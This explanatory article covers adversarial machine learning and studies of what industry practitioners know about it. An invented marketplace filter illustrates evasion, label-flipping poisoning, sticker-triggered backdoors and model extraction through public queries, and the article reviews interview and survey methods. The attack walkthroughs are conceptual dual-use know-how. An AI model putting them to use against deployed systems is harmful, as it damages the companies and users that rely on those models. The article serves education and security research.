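# How industry practitioners picture attacks on machine learning systems

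## What are the attacks, and what is a mental model of them?

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks that work through a machine learning model's data, inputs or outputs, and of defences against them. For example, an attacker might reword a spam message until a filter lets it through, or feed junk into the filter's training data. The people who decide how exposed a company's models are to these attacks are mostly practitioners (the data scientists, machine learning engineers and managers who build, run or oversee the models) rather than security specialists. They choose where the training data comes from, who may query a model and how much detail its answers give, and those choices depend in part on what they think an attacker can do.

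Researchers have therefore started asking practitioners how they picture attacks on their own systems, as Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) did in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives current definitions of the attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy in March 2025, with one part for predictive systems, which sort or score things, and another for generative systems such as chatbots. Generative systems face further attacks, such as prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that a language model reads). Predictive systems still made up most industrial applications when the taxonomy appeared, and the older attacks are easiest to see in them.

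### A marketplace and its model

In an invented online marketplace for second-hand goods, sellers upload photos, and a model sorts each one into "allowed" or "forbidden" to keep weapons and medicines off the site. The seller immediately sees the verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Large sellers can submit photos in bulk through a public API and get the same output. Shoppers can report forbidden photos that the model allowed, and sellers can report harmless ones that it blocked. Every week, engineers retrain the model on the reported photos, using the reports as labels. Staff check only a few of the reports.

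To produce and run this model, the engineers collect the reported photos, clean the data, train the model, test it on photos they held back, and deploy the new version behind the upload page. These steps are the model's pipeline. The pipeline is part of a larger workflow, which also includes the seller accounts, the database of reports, the staff who hear appeals, and perhaps a second model that suggests prices.

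Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts, what the attacker can control, what the attacker knows, and the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system unusable, make it give wrong answers, or get private information out of it. Anyone with an account on the marketplace can upload a photo, which gives them control over the model's input. Anyone can also read the verdict, which gives them query access, and file a report, which gives them control over a piece of the training data. The company built all three features on purpose, because sellers want quick answers and the model needs fresh examples, so this access is not a software flaw.

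An account holder has black-box access to a model, which means they can send it inputs and see its outputs but can't see its internals. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical kind, since the attacker needs only interfaces "readily available for normal use". A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the settings. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

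A threat model specifies who might attack a system, what access and knowledge they would have, and what they would want to achieve. NIST's glossary entry *threat modeling* describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. One threat model for the marketplace would be a seller with an ordinary account and black-box access who wants to get a photo of a flick knife past the filter.

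### Five attacks through the front door

That seller's attack is **evasion**: changing an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Researchers call the altered photo an adversarial example. In the textbook version, the seller looks for the smallest change that flips the verdict. Write *x* for the original photo, *δ* for the change to its pixels and *f* for the model. The problem is then to

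minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = "allowed",

where ‖*δ*‖₂ measures the size of the change (square every pixel difference, add them up, take the root). If *δ* is small enough, a person looking at the new photo still sees a knife. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in this form. In 2013 they and, independently, Biggio and colleagues showed how to attack neural networks and simpler models by optimisation, using the model's own gradients to find out which pixels to push and in which direction. The idea is older than that. Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, had shown in 2004 that linear spam filters have the same weakness.

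Computing gradients requires white-box access, but a seller with only black-box access can estimate them by repeatedly altering some of the photo's pixels, uploading it, and keeping the changes that lower the score for "forbidden". Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Real attackers often skip the mathematics. The same taxonomy describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake login pages that collect passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring the images. A seller who photographs the knife half wrapped in a towel is using a similar trick.

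**Poisoning** happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with training data to make the model worse or to control some of its outputs. On the marketplace, an attacker can do this with just the report button. Suppose a group of sellers wants a rival's garden shears off the site. They report photos of shears as forbidden, week after week, until the engineers retrain the model on those labels and it begins to block shears. This is label flipping, one of the simplest forms of poisoning, because the attackers change the labels but not the pictures. They could also file false reports at random, so that the model gets worse at everything and the company has to switch it off. That attack is easier to notice because the engineers' routine tests show a broad loss of accuracy, although the tests are less reliable if their photos get labels from the same reports. The first known poisoning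 attack dates from 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues misled a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms.

A **backdoor**, in AML, is a trigger pattern that a model learns in training and that later forces a chosen output. Gu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and gave those images the label they wanted. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. A knife seller on the marketplace could use a round green sticker as the trigger. The seller uploads photos of forbidden goods with the sticker in view, the model blocks them, and a handful of accounts report each block as a mistake. After retraining, the model associates the sticker with "allowed", so the seller puts one next to every knife. The attacker must influence both the training data and, later, the input, a combination that Vassilev and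 colleagues find in no other class of attack. The attack is also hard to notice, since photos without the sticker get the same verdicts as before and test results may barely change.

In ordinary IT security, "backdoor" means hidden access to a piece of software, which has little in common with a backdoor in machine learning apart from the secrecy.

In **model extraction**, also called model stealing, the attacker copies a model's behaviour by querying it and training another model on the answers. A competitor of the marketplace could send fifty thousand product photos through the bulk interface, store the verdicts and scores, and train its own model on them. It would then have a filter that behaves much like the original, without having to gather years of reports. Tramèr and colleagues first demonstrated such attacks in 2016 on several online prediction services. Vassilev and colleagues cite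 a proof that an exact copy is impossible to extract, and a result that even a functionally equivalent one takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Attackers seldom need either, because a copy that does about as well on ordinary product photos is already commercially useful. A copy also helps with evasion. The knife seller can work out an evasion on it, with full white-box access and no suspicious uploads, and then try the finished photo on the real site, since evasions that work on one model often work on another.

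**Membership inference** means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. The marketplace trains on reported photos, so whoever can show that a photo was in the training set has learned that someone filed a report about it. An investigator with a copy of the photo might want to know exactly that. The method exploits the tendency of models to do better on examples they have already seen. Yeom and colleagues turned this into a one-line test. Let ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer on photo *x* gets further from the correct label *y*. The attacker declares *x* a member if

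ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) < *τ*,

with the threshold *τ* set at the average loss on training examples. In 2017 Shokri and colleagues had used a far more expensive method, which trains thousands of imitation models on known data in order to learn what "seen before" looks like. For all the difference in cost, Vassilev and colleagues report, the two perform similarly in precision when the attacker can tolerate few false alarms. For a knife photo the stakes are modest. They are higher for a model trained on patients with a rare disease, where mere presence in the data gives away a diagnosis.

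A defence against one of these attacks may do nothing against another. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the trained model, which bounds how well membership inference can succeed. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data but doesn't prevent anyone from copying the model's behaviour.

### An attack that needs a break-in

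Conventional IT security means protections, such as access control, encryption and patching, that do not depend on machine learning. Bieringer and colleagues call it non-AML security. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar distinction, leaving attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

In one such attack on the marketplace, a thief sends an engineer a fake login page, collects the engineer's password, signs in to the company's cloud storage and downloads the model file. As in extraction, an outsider ends up with the company's filter, though the thief gets the original instead of an imitation. The two attacks require different defenses. A second login factor or tighter access rights might have stopped the thief, but they would not stop the competitor with fifty thousand photos, who never logs in to anything private. A cap on queries would slow the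 competitor down but would not affect the thief.

The remedies also differ in how trustworthy they are. Much of modern cryptography rests on proofs that hold under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs, so most AML defences are used because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. They add that a determined attacker with resources can get around query limits.

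| Attack on the marketplace | What the attacker touches | Where the effect appears | Break-in needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The photo the attacker uploads | The verdict on that photo | No |
| Poisoning | Reports, and through them the training labels | Verdicts after the next retraining, on many photos or on a chosen few | No |
| Backdoor | Reports on photos with the trigger, then later uploads with the trigger | Verdicts on photos with the trigger, after retraining | No |
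| Model extraction | The public interface, with a great many queries | Outside the company, in the attacker's copy | No |
| Membership inference | The public interface, with queries about a known photo | In what the attacker learns about that photo; the model stays as it was | No |
| Theft of the model file (conventional) | An engineer's password and the company's storage | Outside the company, in the attacker's possession | Yes |

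The "No" in the last column applies to this marketplace, but not to every system. If the company trained only on photos that its own staff took and labelled, a poisoner would have to get into the storage or bribe someone. Vassilev and colleagues concede that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. But they also list real cases in which the system, like the marketplace, kept learning from whatever outsiders sent it. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's spam filter. In another case, someone submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to the malware-checking service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family.

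Attackers can also use more than one attack. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by the direction of harm. Poisoning runs from data to model, membership inference from model to data, and extraction from one model to another. They leave out classical evasion because earlier surveys cover it well. They also collect evidence that the attacks interact. For instance, poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, and a backdoor can make a later extraction less effective. Listing each attack in its own row is therefore a simplification, but a workable one for finding out which attacks a person has in mind.

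### Mental models

A mental model is a person's lasting, simplified internal picture of how a system works, which they use to reason about it. The idea comes from cognitive science, where two books called *Mental Models* appeared in the 1980s, one written by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens. Bieringer and colleagues use the definition from a 1998 article by James Doyle and David Ford, who describe mental models as relatively enduring and accessible, but limited. "Enduring" distinguishes a mental model from an opinion formed on the spot. "Accessible" means that the person can call it to mind, so a researcher may be able to learn what it is. "Limited" means that it leaves things out and may be wrong. Researchers in human-computer interaction adopted the concept early to find out why people misuse software, and it spread from there to usable security,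 which studies how people cope with security technology.

Security researchers distinguish two kinds of component in a mental model. Structural components are the parts a person sees in a system, and functional components are the relations of cause and flow the person sees between those parts. In a drawing, these are roughly the boxes and the arrows. Suppose two engineers at the marketplace both draw boxes for the upload page, the report database, the training step and the model. One adds an arrow from the report database to training. The other thinks of reports as a matter for customer service and leaves that arrow out. If asked how a stranger could change the model's behaviour, the first engineer can trace a route that starts at the report button, while the second will probably look for a way into the servers. Picturing an attack means picturing such a route, from something the attacker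 touches to the place where the effect appears. People can miss the route because their mental model lacks a box or an arrow.

Researchers use the term "mental model" in slightly different ways. *Peeking Into the Black Box* (Schaewitz, Lakotta et al., 2021) uses "functional mental models" of encryption to mean a basic understanding of what encryption can and cannot protect, which a good metaphor might convey without expert detail.

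People's mental models of encryption also help explain behaviour that otherwise looks puzzling. Wu and Zappala (2018), in *When is a Tree Really a Truck?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States by phone and had them diagram what encryption does. They found four models, some much more detailed than others, but all treated encryption as a way to keep out anyone without the key. That picture is serviceable, but the participants also thought of encryption as something companies apply to stored data, and saw personal use as being for wrongdoers or the paranoid. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to install an encryption tool, however easy it is to use.

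A study of HTTPS went further by including professionals. HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and uses a certificate to check that the site is the one it claims to be. For *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn't Need 2FA*, first published in 2019, Krombholz, Busse and colleagues asked 18 ordinary users and 12 system administrators to draw what happens when they send an encrypted message, shop online and bank online. Eleven of the users drew a central service that encrypts the data and passes it on. HTTPS has no such service, because the browser and the website do this work themselves. Several users confused encryption with authentication, which means proving who someone is. One of them, quoted in the title, thought that banks' demand for a second login factor (2FA) proved HTTPS must be weak. Another, who tended to forget passwords, thought the padlock symbol in the browser was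 a request to log in and would click around to make it disappear. This looks reckless, but it makes sense given what the user thought the padlock meant.

All 12 administrators produced drawings that largely matched the correct model of HTTPS, compared with 7 of the 18 users. Yet most administrators could recite the steps of the protocol but not explain their purpose. They also tended to treat encryption and checking the server's identity as unrelated, although encryption doesn't protect data sent to an impostor. In a 2020 poster of the study, Krombholz and colleagues conclude that wrong mental models lead users to mistrust HTTPS and administrators to configure it incorrectly. They recommend that software encrypt by default and make the link between certificates and encryption clear during set-up. The evidence consists of interviews and drawings from 30 people. The link between mental models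 and behaviour rests on the users' own accounts and is only inferred for the administrators, since the researchers did not watch them configure a server.

Machine learning practitioners resemble those administrators more than the ordinary users because they know their systems' steps in detail. Researchers need to find out whether practitioners also see what an attacker could do at each step. But their mental models are harder to judge right or wrong. A researcher can find the errors in a drawing of HTTPS by comparing it with the published specification. For attacks on machine learning, a taxonomy lists what is possible, but what is likely depends on the system. An engineer at the marketplace who never thinks of poisoning has missed a vulnerability, while one whose model learns only from measurements taken inside a locked plant may have good reason to leave poisoning out.

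## How do researchers find out what practitioners picture?

To learn what practitioners picture on their own, researchers have to let them talk before explaining the attacks. An engineer who agrees that poisoning is a worry after reading a description of it may never have thought of it before. Bieringer and colleagues therefore let participants talk first in their interviews. Borrowing from the studies of encryption and HTTPS, they also had participants draw what they pictured.

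### Fifteen interviews and a whiteboard

Two large multinational companies turned the researchers down after internal risk assessments. The researchers then approached smaller firms, where they could speak to the decision-makers directly. They found most of these firms through start-up databases such as Crunchbase, where they looked for European AI companies that had raised more than a million dollars. They contacted people on LinkedIn and by email, and offered each participant a €20 voucher.

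All 15 participants worked at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, four of them at companies with fewer than ten. Eight were in management. Of the 14 who returned a background questionnaire, nine had a PhD and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning. They took an eight-question quiz on machine learning and got 6.64 right on average, compared with 2.66 expected from guessing. Gaps in how they picture attacks are therefore unlikely to come from not knowing how models work. Some participants passed the invitation to colleagues, and seven of the 15 came from three companies, so the study covers at most 11 companies.

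The interviews lasted about 40 minutes and took place remotely, with a shared digital whiteboard. They went as follows:

1. The participant filled in the background questionnaire, which covered their job, company and training.
2. In the interview, the participant described a machine learning project they were working on, its goal, and who else was involved.
3. They drew the project's pipeline on the whiteboard and said which part was crucial to the business. The interviewers told them that there was no wrong way to draw it.
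4. The interviewers asked open questions about security. Had the participant run into any security problems? Where in the pipeline did these start, and how did they develop from there? What would an adversary want? Were there other possible threats, and what countermeasures were in place?
5. Only then did the participant read short descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference. They said whether each was relevant to their project and, if so, added it to the sketch in a different colour.
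6. After the interview, the participant took the quiz and rated how familiar they had been with a list of named attacks. The researchers left this until last so that the names would not give anything away.

Anything participants mentioned or drew in the fourth step came from their own mental models. The fifth step shows whether they could apply an idea to their system after reading a description of it. The order matters because once participants had read about poisoning, the researchers could no longer find out whether they would have thought of it themselves. Colours distinguish the two kinds of answer in the finished drawing. One participant, who worked in business intelligence, marked some attacks in red before reading the descriptions and others in blue afterwards. The researchers still needed the conversation to interpret the marks, because a red star on another participant's sketch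 stood for the most important part of the pipeline, not for an attack.

The questions about where a problem starts and how it develops also help elicit functional components, the arrows in a person's mental model. A participant can circle the training data as "vulnerable" without knowing how an attacker would reach it. Asking how the problem spreads gives them a reason to draw an arrow.

Participants' mentions of attacks were only partly unprompted. The questionnaire in the first step thanked people for joining a study about security in machine learning and asked whether they had ever taken a course in adversarial machine learning, so everyone who filled it in beforehand had seen the name of the field before drawing anything. This makes it more telling when someone failed to mention any such attack, and slightly less telling when someone did. An omission is still hard to interpret, because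 a participant may never have heard of the attack, may consider it irrelevant to their product, or may not want to discuss a weakness with outsiders.

The descriptions were brief. The evasion text described a picture of a dog that a classifier labels a "cat" after a slight change. The poisoning text described a classifier that calls every image with a smiley a cat, and it mentioned installing a "backdoor" without explaining the word. The membership inference text explained that some algorithms are more confident on data they have seen in training. None of the three specified what access the attacker would need, so participants had to come up with the attacker's route themselves. This is useful for studying mental models, but it also leaves room for a participant to imagine a break-in. Model extraction was not among the three published descriptions, so the study's findings about it come largely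 from participants who raised it on their own. However, one participant's sketch includes reverse engineering among the attacks that participant had been shown.

### A date that cannot be right

Bieringer and colleagues write that they held their interviews between April and July 2019, and that the interviews were remote because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which had not begun by then. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2021 workshop abstract by Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, is an earlier account of the same 15 interviews. It also attributes the remote format to COVID-19 but does not date the interviews.

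The printed year is most likely a misprint for 2020. It can't be right, because the researchers based their choice of attack descriptions partly on an industry study from 2020. Summer 2021 is harder to rule out, because one of the start-up lists they used for recruitment has a web address dated April 2021, but interviews that summer would have left little time for analysis before the workshop. The 2022 paper contains other small errors. For example, it gives 14 men and one woman for the 14 people who returned the questionnaire, while the workshop abstract gives 13 men and one woman. Whichever year is right, the interviews took place before chatbots based on large language models became widespread, and the participants were mostly talking about systems that classify or predict.

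### From sentences to codes

To find patterns in the text of fifteen conversations, Bieringer and colleagues used coding, which in this kind of research means attaching short labels to passages. If an engineer said, "Somebody could copy our filter, but who would bother?", a coder might attach two codes from the study's list, "model stealing" and "doubting attacker".

The team went through the transcripts and drawings twice, creating codes as they read (open coding). They then grouped the codes into categories (axial coding) and related these to their research questions (selective coding). After agreeing on a final codebook, they coded everything again. The published list has 75 codes for the interviews, in twelve groups such as "AML attacks", "security threats" and "confusion", and 44 for the drawings. Two of the drawing codes, "attacks pointwise" and "attacks causal", distinguish people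 who marked a vulnerable spot from those who drew how an attack unfolds.

Coding involves judgement, so researchers commonly check whether two coders attach the same labels. The simplest check is the share of decisions on which they agree, but two coders who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each coder used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

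On the transcripts the coders agreed 989 times and disagreed 136 times, so

*p*ₒ = 989 / (989 + 136) = 0.879.

Bieringer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for the transcripts but not the chance agreement behind it. Solving the formula for *p*ₑ gives

*p*ₑ = (0.879 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.58,

and putting that back in confirms the result: (0.879 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.71. So the coders agreed on 88% of their decisions where chance would have produced about 58%, and they covered some 71% of the distance between chance and perfection.

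A chance agreement of 58% makes more sense if each decision was yes or no, such as whether a given code applies to a given passage, than if the coders were picking one label out of 75. Two coders who each answer "no" 70% of the time will agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of decisions. If they were picking from 75 labels and used them all equally often, chance agreement would be just over 1%.

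For the drawings, the reported kappa is 0.85, but with 42 disagreements among 275 codes, the raw agreement is also 0.85. The two can only be equal if chance agreement was practically zero. Either the researchers calculated chance differently for the drawings, or the published figure is the raw agreement. This doesn't matter much for the study's conclusions, because even with a chance agreement of 58%, the kappa would be about 0.63, just above the researchers' minimum of 0.61 for good agreement.

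A high kappa shows only that two people applied a codebook consistently. They helped to write that codebook, and may have conducted the interviews themselves. Two coders can agree that a sentence shows "confusion" when the speaker knew exactly what they meant. Bieringer and colleagues accept that their findings are open to interpretation, and report that most disagreements were about how relevant the technical and organisational details were. The team's backgrounds ranged from machine learning security to economic geography, which helps to explain these disagreements.

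### Five other studies

Other researchers have questioned practitioners in different ways, and the differences limit how far anyone can compare their numbers.

The earliest of these studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), came from a team at Microsoft that interviewed 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. The sample is almost the opposite of the whiteboard study's, since 18 of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees and none was a start-up. Twenty-two worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity. The interviewers took respondents through a list of 11 attacks and asked them to pick the one that would hurt their organisation most. Because respondents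 chose from a list, their answers measure concern, not which attacks come to mind. The published votes add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations was allowed only one.

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) used an online survey that ran from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 94 completed the questionnaire. The researchers removed the students, which left 83 practitioners. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports this number correctly, but *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as interviews with 72 participants.

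The survey named four attacks, briefly explained each, and asked respondents to tick whether they knew it. The explanations were meant to keep respondents from marking an attack as unknown because they knew it under another name. They may also have led some people to recognise attacks they had hardly thought about. The open questions came in an earlier pilot, in which 41 practitioners and 32 students described threats to machine learning in their own words. Two coders sorted these answers, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.93, and Boenisch and colleagues used the answers to decide which attacks and defences to list in the main survey.

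The survey by Grosse and colleagues has the largest sample, with 139 replies. The two lead authors also led the whiteboard study, and they kept its order of questions. People first described, in a free-text box, the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI. They later read short descriptions of specific attacks, without the names, and rated how relevant each one was. One of these attacks, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training, was made up. Respondents rated it as clearly less relevant than the real attacks, which suggests that most of them were reading the descriptions rather than marking every attack as relevant. A few did report high concern about it.

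Grosse and colleagues calculated beforehand that their statistical tests needed between 67 and 97 people, depending on the test. They recruited through their own networks and through online communities for practitioners. The survey was still running after the Log4j vulnerability became public in December 2021, since one reply mentions it. Agreement between the coders varied. For respondents' reasons for finding an attack relevant or irrelevant, the eight kappas ranged from 0.53 to 0.79, with two below 0.61, so the researchers counted only the codes that both coders had assigned.

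Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, tried hardest to keep the topic from influencing who took part. They advertised a 90-minute interview for $89 on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, without mentioning security or privacy. They invited 23 people and dropped two who lacked the required experience. The remaining 21 lived on five continents, and far fewer of them had PhDs than in the whiteboard study. The interviewers asked about training and then current projects, to see whether participants would bring up security themselves, before asking about security in general. They defined AML only after the participant had tried to explain it. This approach influences participants' answers less than a questionnaire that names the field at the outset.

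In Mink and colleagues' study, two authors coded each transcript and met to settle their disagreements, most of which were over remarks that one of them had missed. The team chose not to calculate a kappa. They wanted to find out what stops people from defending their models, not to measure how common each obstacle is.

The most recent paper has the smallest sample. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, chosen from 24 people who had responded to posters at the 2023 Women in Cybersecurity conference or to a notice on a university's alumni board. The survey took ten minutes and paid $5. Nine of the 12 had worked in security. The paper gives the share aged 25 to 34 as about 64%, which fits 7 of 11 people but no whole number out of 12, so at least one answer seems to be missing.

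| Study | When | Method and sample | How specific attacks came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Published 2020 | Interviews at 28 organisations, covering two roles at each | Respondents chose one from a list of 11 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | April to July, probably 2020 (printed as 2019) | Interviews and drawings, 15 people | Three descriptions, after open questions |
| Boenisch and colleagues | July to October 2020 | Online survey, 83 people | Four attacks, with names and explanations |
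| Grosse and colleagues | Still running after December 2021; published 2022 | Online survey, 139 people | Descriptions without names, after an open question |
| Mink and colleagues | Published 2023 | Interviews, 21 people | Definition of AML, after open questions |
| Kakkad and colleagues | Recruited in part at a 2023 conference; published 2026 | Online survey, 12 people | Direct questions about AML |

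The evidence is older than the publication dates suggest. A 2026 paper on what practitioners think about AML is based partly on people who answered a poster in 2023.

### What can a count of 15 people support?

Five of the 15 people in the whiteboard study did not mention AML at all until the interviewers asked about it. It is tempting to conclude that a third of practitioners don't think of these attacks. But suppose the 15 had been a random sample of all practitioners. The true share *p* could then be any value that would not make a count of five very surprising. The usual 95% interval runs from the *p* at which five or more such people would turn up only 2.5% of the time to the *p* at which five or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The chance of exactly *k* such people among 15 is

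C(15, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 15. Adding up the relevant terms gives a lower limit of about 12% and an upper limit of about 62%. So the count is compatible with a blind spot that affects one practitioner in eight, and also with one that affects most of the profession. The same proportion among 139 people would narrow the interval to roughly 25% to 42%. Among 12 people, it would run from about 10% to 65%.

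Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume 15 independent answers. Three of the participants worked at the same healthcare company and may well have had the same system and security briefing in mind. Comparisons within the sample, such as between managers and engineers, are based on even less evidence. Bieringer and colleagues write that their findings do not generalise beyond the sample.

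Small samples are much better at showing which ideas exist than how common they are. If a fifth of practitioners hold a belief and would mention it in an interview, the chance of hearing it at least once in 15 random interviews is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%. For a belief held by one in twenty, it is 54%. Interviewers therefore often stop at "saturation", the point at which new conversations bring up no new topics. Bieringer and colleagues found nothing new emerging after eight interviews and stopped at 15. Saturation is good evidence that they had found the common ideas among people like their participants, but it doesn't show how common each idea is.

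A larger sample doesn't correct for who agrees to take part. Grosse and colleagues report that nine people looked at their questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had never come across the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. These people's answers would have lowered the average. Boenisch and colleagues told respondents that the survey was about security and privacy awareness and didn't pay them, which they accept may have attracted people who were already interested. Surveys like these probably overstate how much practitioners know about attacks on their models. The Upwork interviews avoid that problem, but freelancers may know less than permanent staff about how their clients run and protect a model.

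## Which attacks do practitioners think of unprompted?

Practitioners seldom name a specific attack on a model before someone describes one to them. The largest body of evidence comes from the first question in a survey by Grosse and colleagues, which asked 139 people about the most pressing security challenges in their daily work and their organisation's AI systems. Nearly everyone answered, but the two coders agreed on only seven mentions of poisoning, three of evasion and one of model stealing. Their list of codes for this question doesn't include membership inference or backdoors, so presumably nobody mentioned either.

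Most people wrote about something other than adversarial machine learning (AML), which came up 21 times, including general remarks. The coders counted 52 references to data, 35 to conventional IT security, 20 to organisational problems such as convincing colleagues of a risk, 16 to privacy, and 10 to ordinary machine learning problems such as outdated models. One reply could receive several codes, so these are counts of mentions rather than people.

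Grosse and colleagues asked respondents for pressing challenges, not for a list of known attacks. Someone who knew about model extraction but worried more about patient records could reasonably leave it out, and fewer than a quarter of respondents gave more than one concern. They write that they had "explicitly asked" about AML, but the printed question doesn't mention it. Some answers were also too vague to classify. For example, "data security" could mean a locked server room or a defence against poisoning.

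Even so, 21 mentions is low for this sample. Forty of the 139 participants had taken a course in AML, and one of the online communities where the researchers recruited is devoted to a toolkit for testing models against attacks.

### What came up in interviews

Even in interviews, which give people more time to think of something, five of the 15 participants in the whiteboard study by Bieringer and colleagues never mentioned adversarial machine learning until the interviewers asked about it. Three of those five then said they felt unsure about the subject, so they probably hadn't considered such attacks and decided they don't matter.

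Participants raised the possibility of losing the model more often in these interviews than in the survey. The coders recorded model stealing six times, but each time together with "code breach", their label for a leak of the company's software. One participant said it would be bad if people stole the models or the training data, but didn't say how they would do it. Another, who reported no training in security or AML, described model extraction: "Somebody could send us 100.000 images and collect all the results", then try to build a model from them. Practitioners worry about losing their models, but few mention that a competitor could copy one just by using it.

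Mink and colleagues asked their 21 interviewees whether they knew of adversarial machine learning (AML), and nearly half did not. Some participants confused it with generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other to produce realistic images or other data. One data scientist, who worked on summarising clients' contracts, knew about security problems with data but had never heard of any with models.

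In the Microsoft study by Kumar and colleagues, only five of 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, although the interviewers had picked organisations with fairly mature machine learning projects. One interviewee described traditional software attacks as "a known unknown" and attacks on models as an "unknown unknown".

These figures can't be averaged into one level of awareness. Someone who doesn't bring up AML may know it well, and people at an organisation without working knowledge of it may still have heard of it.

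### Recall and recognition

Psychologists distinguish between recalling something from memory and recognizing it when you see it. Recognition is usually easier, as in a multiple-choice test compared with an essay exam.

Grosse and colleagues measured something close to both in the same people. Respondents later rated the attacks based on descriptions of them and could write down their reasons.

| Attack | Mentions in answer to the open question | People who gave a reason for finding it relevant after reading a description | People who gave a reason for finding it irrelevant |
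|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 7 | 69 | 51 |
| Evasion | 3 | 54 | 49 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Membership inference | No code | 45 | 45 |

Practitioners mentioned extraction only once unprompted, but 45 could say why it mattered to them after the questionnaire introduced it. Some of those 45 may have first learned of the idea there. Presenting a series of "threats" also encourages people to take each one seriously. Even so, many respondents did not, and the answers on membership inference split evenly.

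Boenisch and colleagues tested only whether respondents recognized four listed attacks: poisoning, evasion, inversion (querying a model to learn about its training data) and impersonation (imitating a victim's data records, for example to gain access). Of the 83 respondents, 24% had heard of none of the four, while more than half had at least heard of these attacks. The paper gives the share for each attack only in a bar chart, but a test found no significant difference between the shares (*χ*² = 1.12 with three degrees of freedom, corrected *p* = 0.77). So poisoning did not stand out here as it did in the open answers to the other survey.

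Model extraction was not one of the four. Since the list reflects the open answers in the pilot, extraction probably came up rarely there, if at all. Oddly, the list of countermeasures from the same pilot included two defences against copying: watermarking a model so that its owner can identify stolen copies, and delaying its answers to slow mass querying.

Boenisch and colleagues also combined answers about attacks and defences into an awareness score, with 0 set at the least aware person in the sample and 1 at the most aware. The median was 0.39, and they call awareness "relatively low". The score only places respondents between those two people, so the median is weak evidence of how much anyone knew. The finding that 24% had heard of nothing on the list is better evidence of low awareness.

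Whether practitioners recognise an attack also depends on what it is called. Most participants in the whiteboard study had heard of "poisoning / backdooring", but few knew the term "neural trojans", which means much the same as backdoors. Bieringer and colleagues had included the obscure term to check whether people would claim to know everything on the list.

### Why did poisoning come first in Kumar's ranking?

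When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would affect each organisation the most, the votes were:

- poisoning: 10
- model stealing: 6
- model inversion: 4
- backdoored models: 4
- membership inference: 3
- adversarial examples: 2

The other five attacks on the list, including adversarial examples made from physical objects, got no votes. Respondents were choosing from a list, so they only had to recognise an attack to vote for it. This may explain why the top two are attacks that practitioners rarely bring up themselves. Only five organisations claimed working knowledge of AML. Even if all five had voted for poisoning, about half of its votes would have come from organisations without that knowledge.

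Allowing each organisation only one choice also affected the result. A mildly worried organisation counted as much as an alarmed one, and an attack that every organisation considered its second-worst threat would have received no votes. This format favours attacks, such as model stealing, that would be disastrous for some companies even if the rest hardly care. A large retail organisation in the study relied on a proprietary algorithm and worried that someone might reverse engineer it, while a company with an easily replaced model has much less to lose.

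Grosse and colleagues, who had people rate every attack separately, got a different ranking. Poisoning again had the highest average, 2.37, but model stealing tied with membership inference for the lowest among the real attacks, at 1.71. The averages include people who gave no rating, so they partly reflect how many respondents couldn't judge an attack. Everyone also saw the attacks in the same order, with poisoning first and model stealing last, and each real attack's average was equal to or lower than the one before it. The researchers suspect that respondents were getting tired, so some of poisoning's lead may come from its place in the questionnaire.

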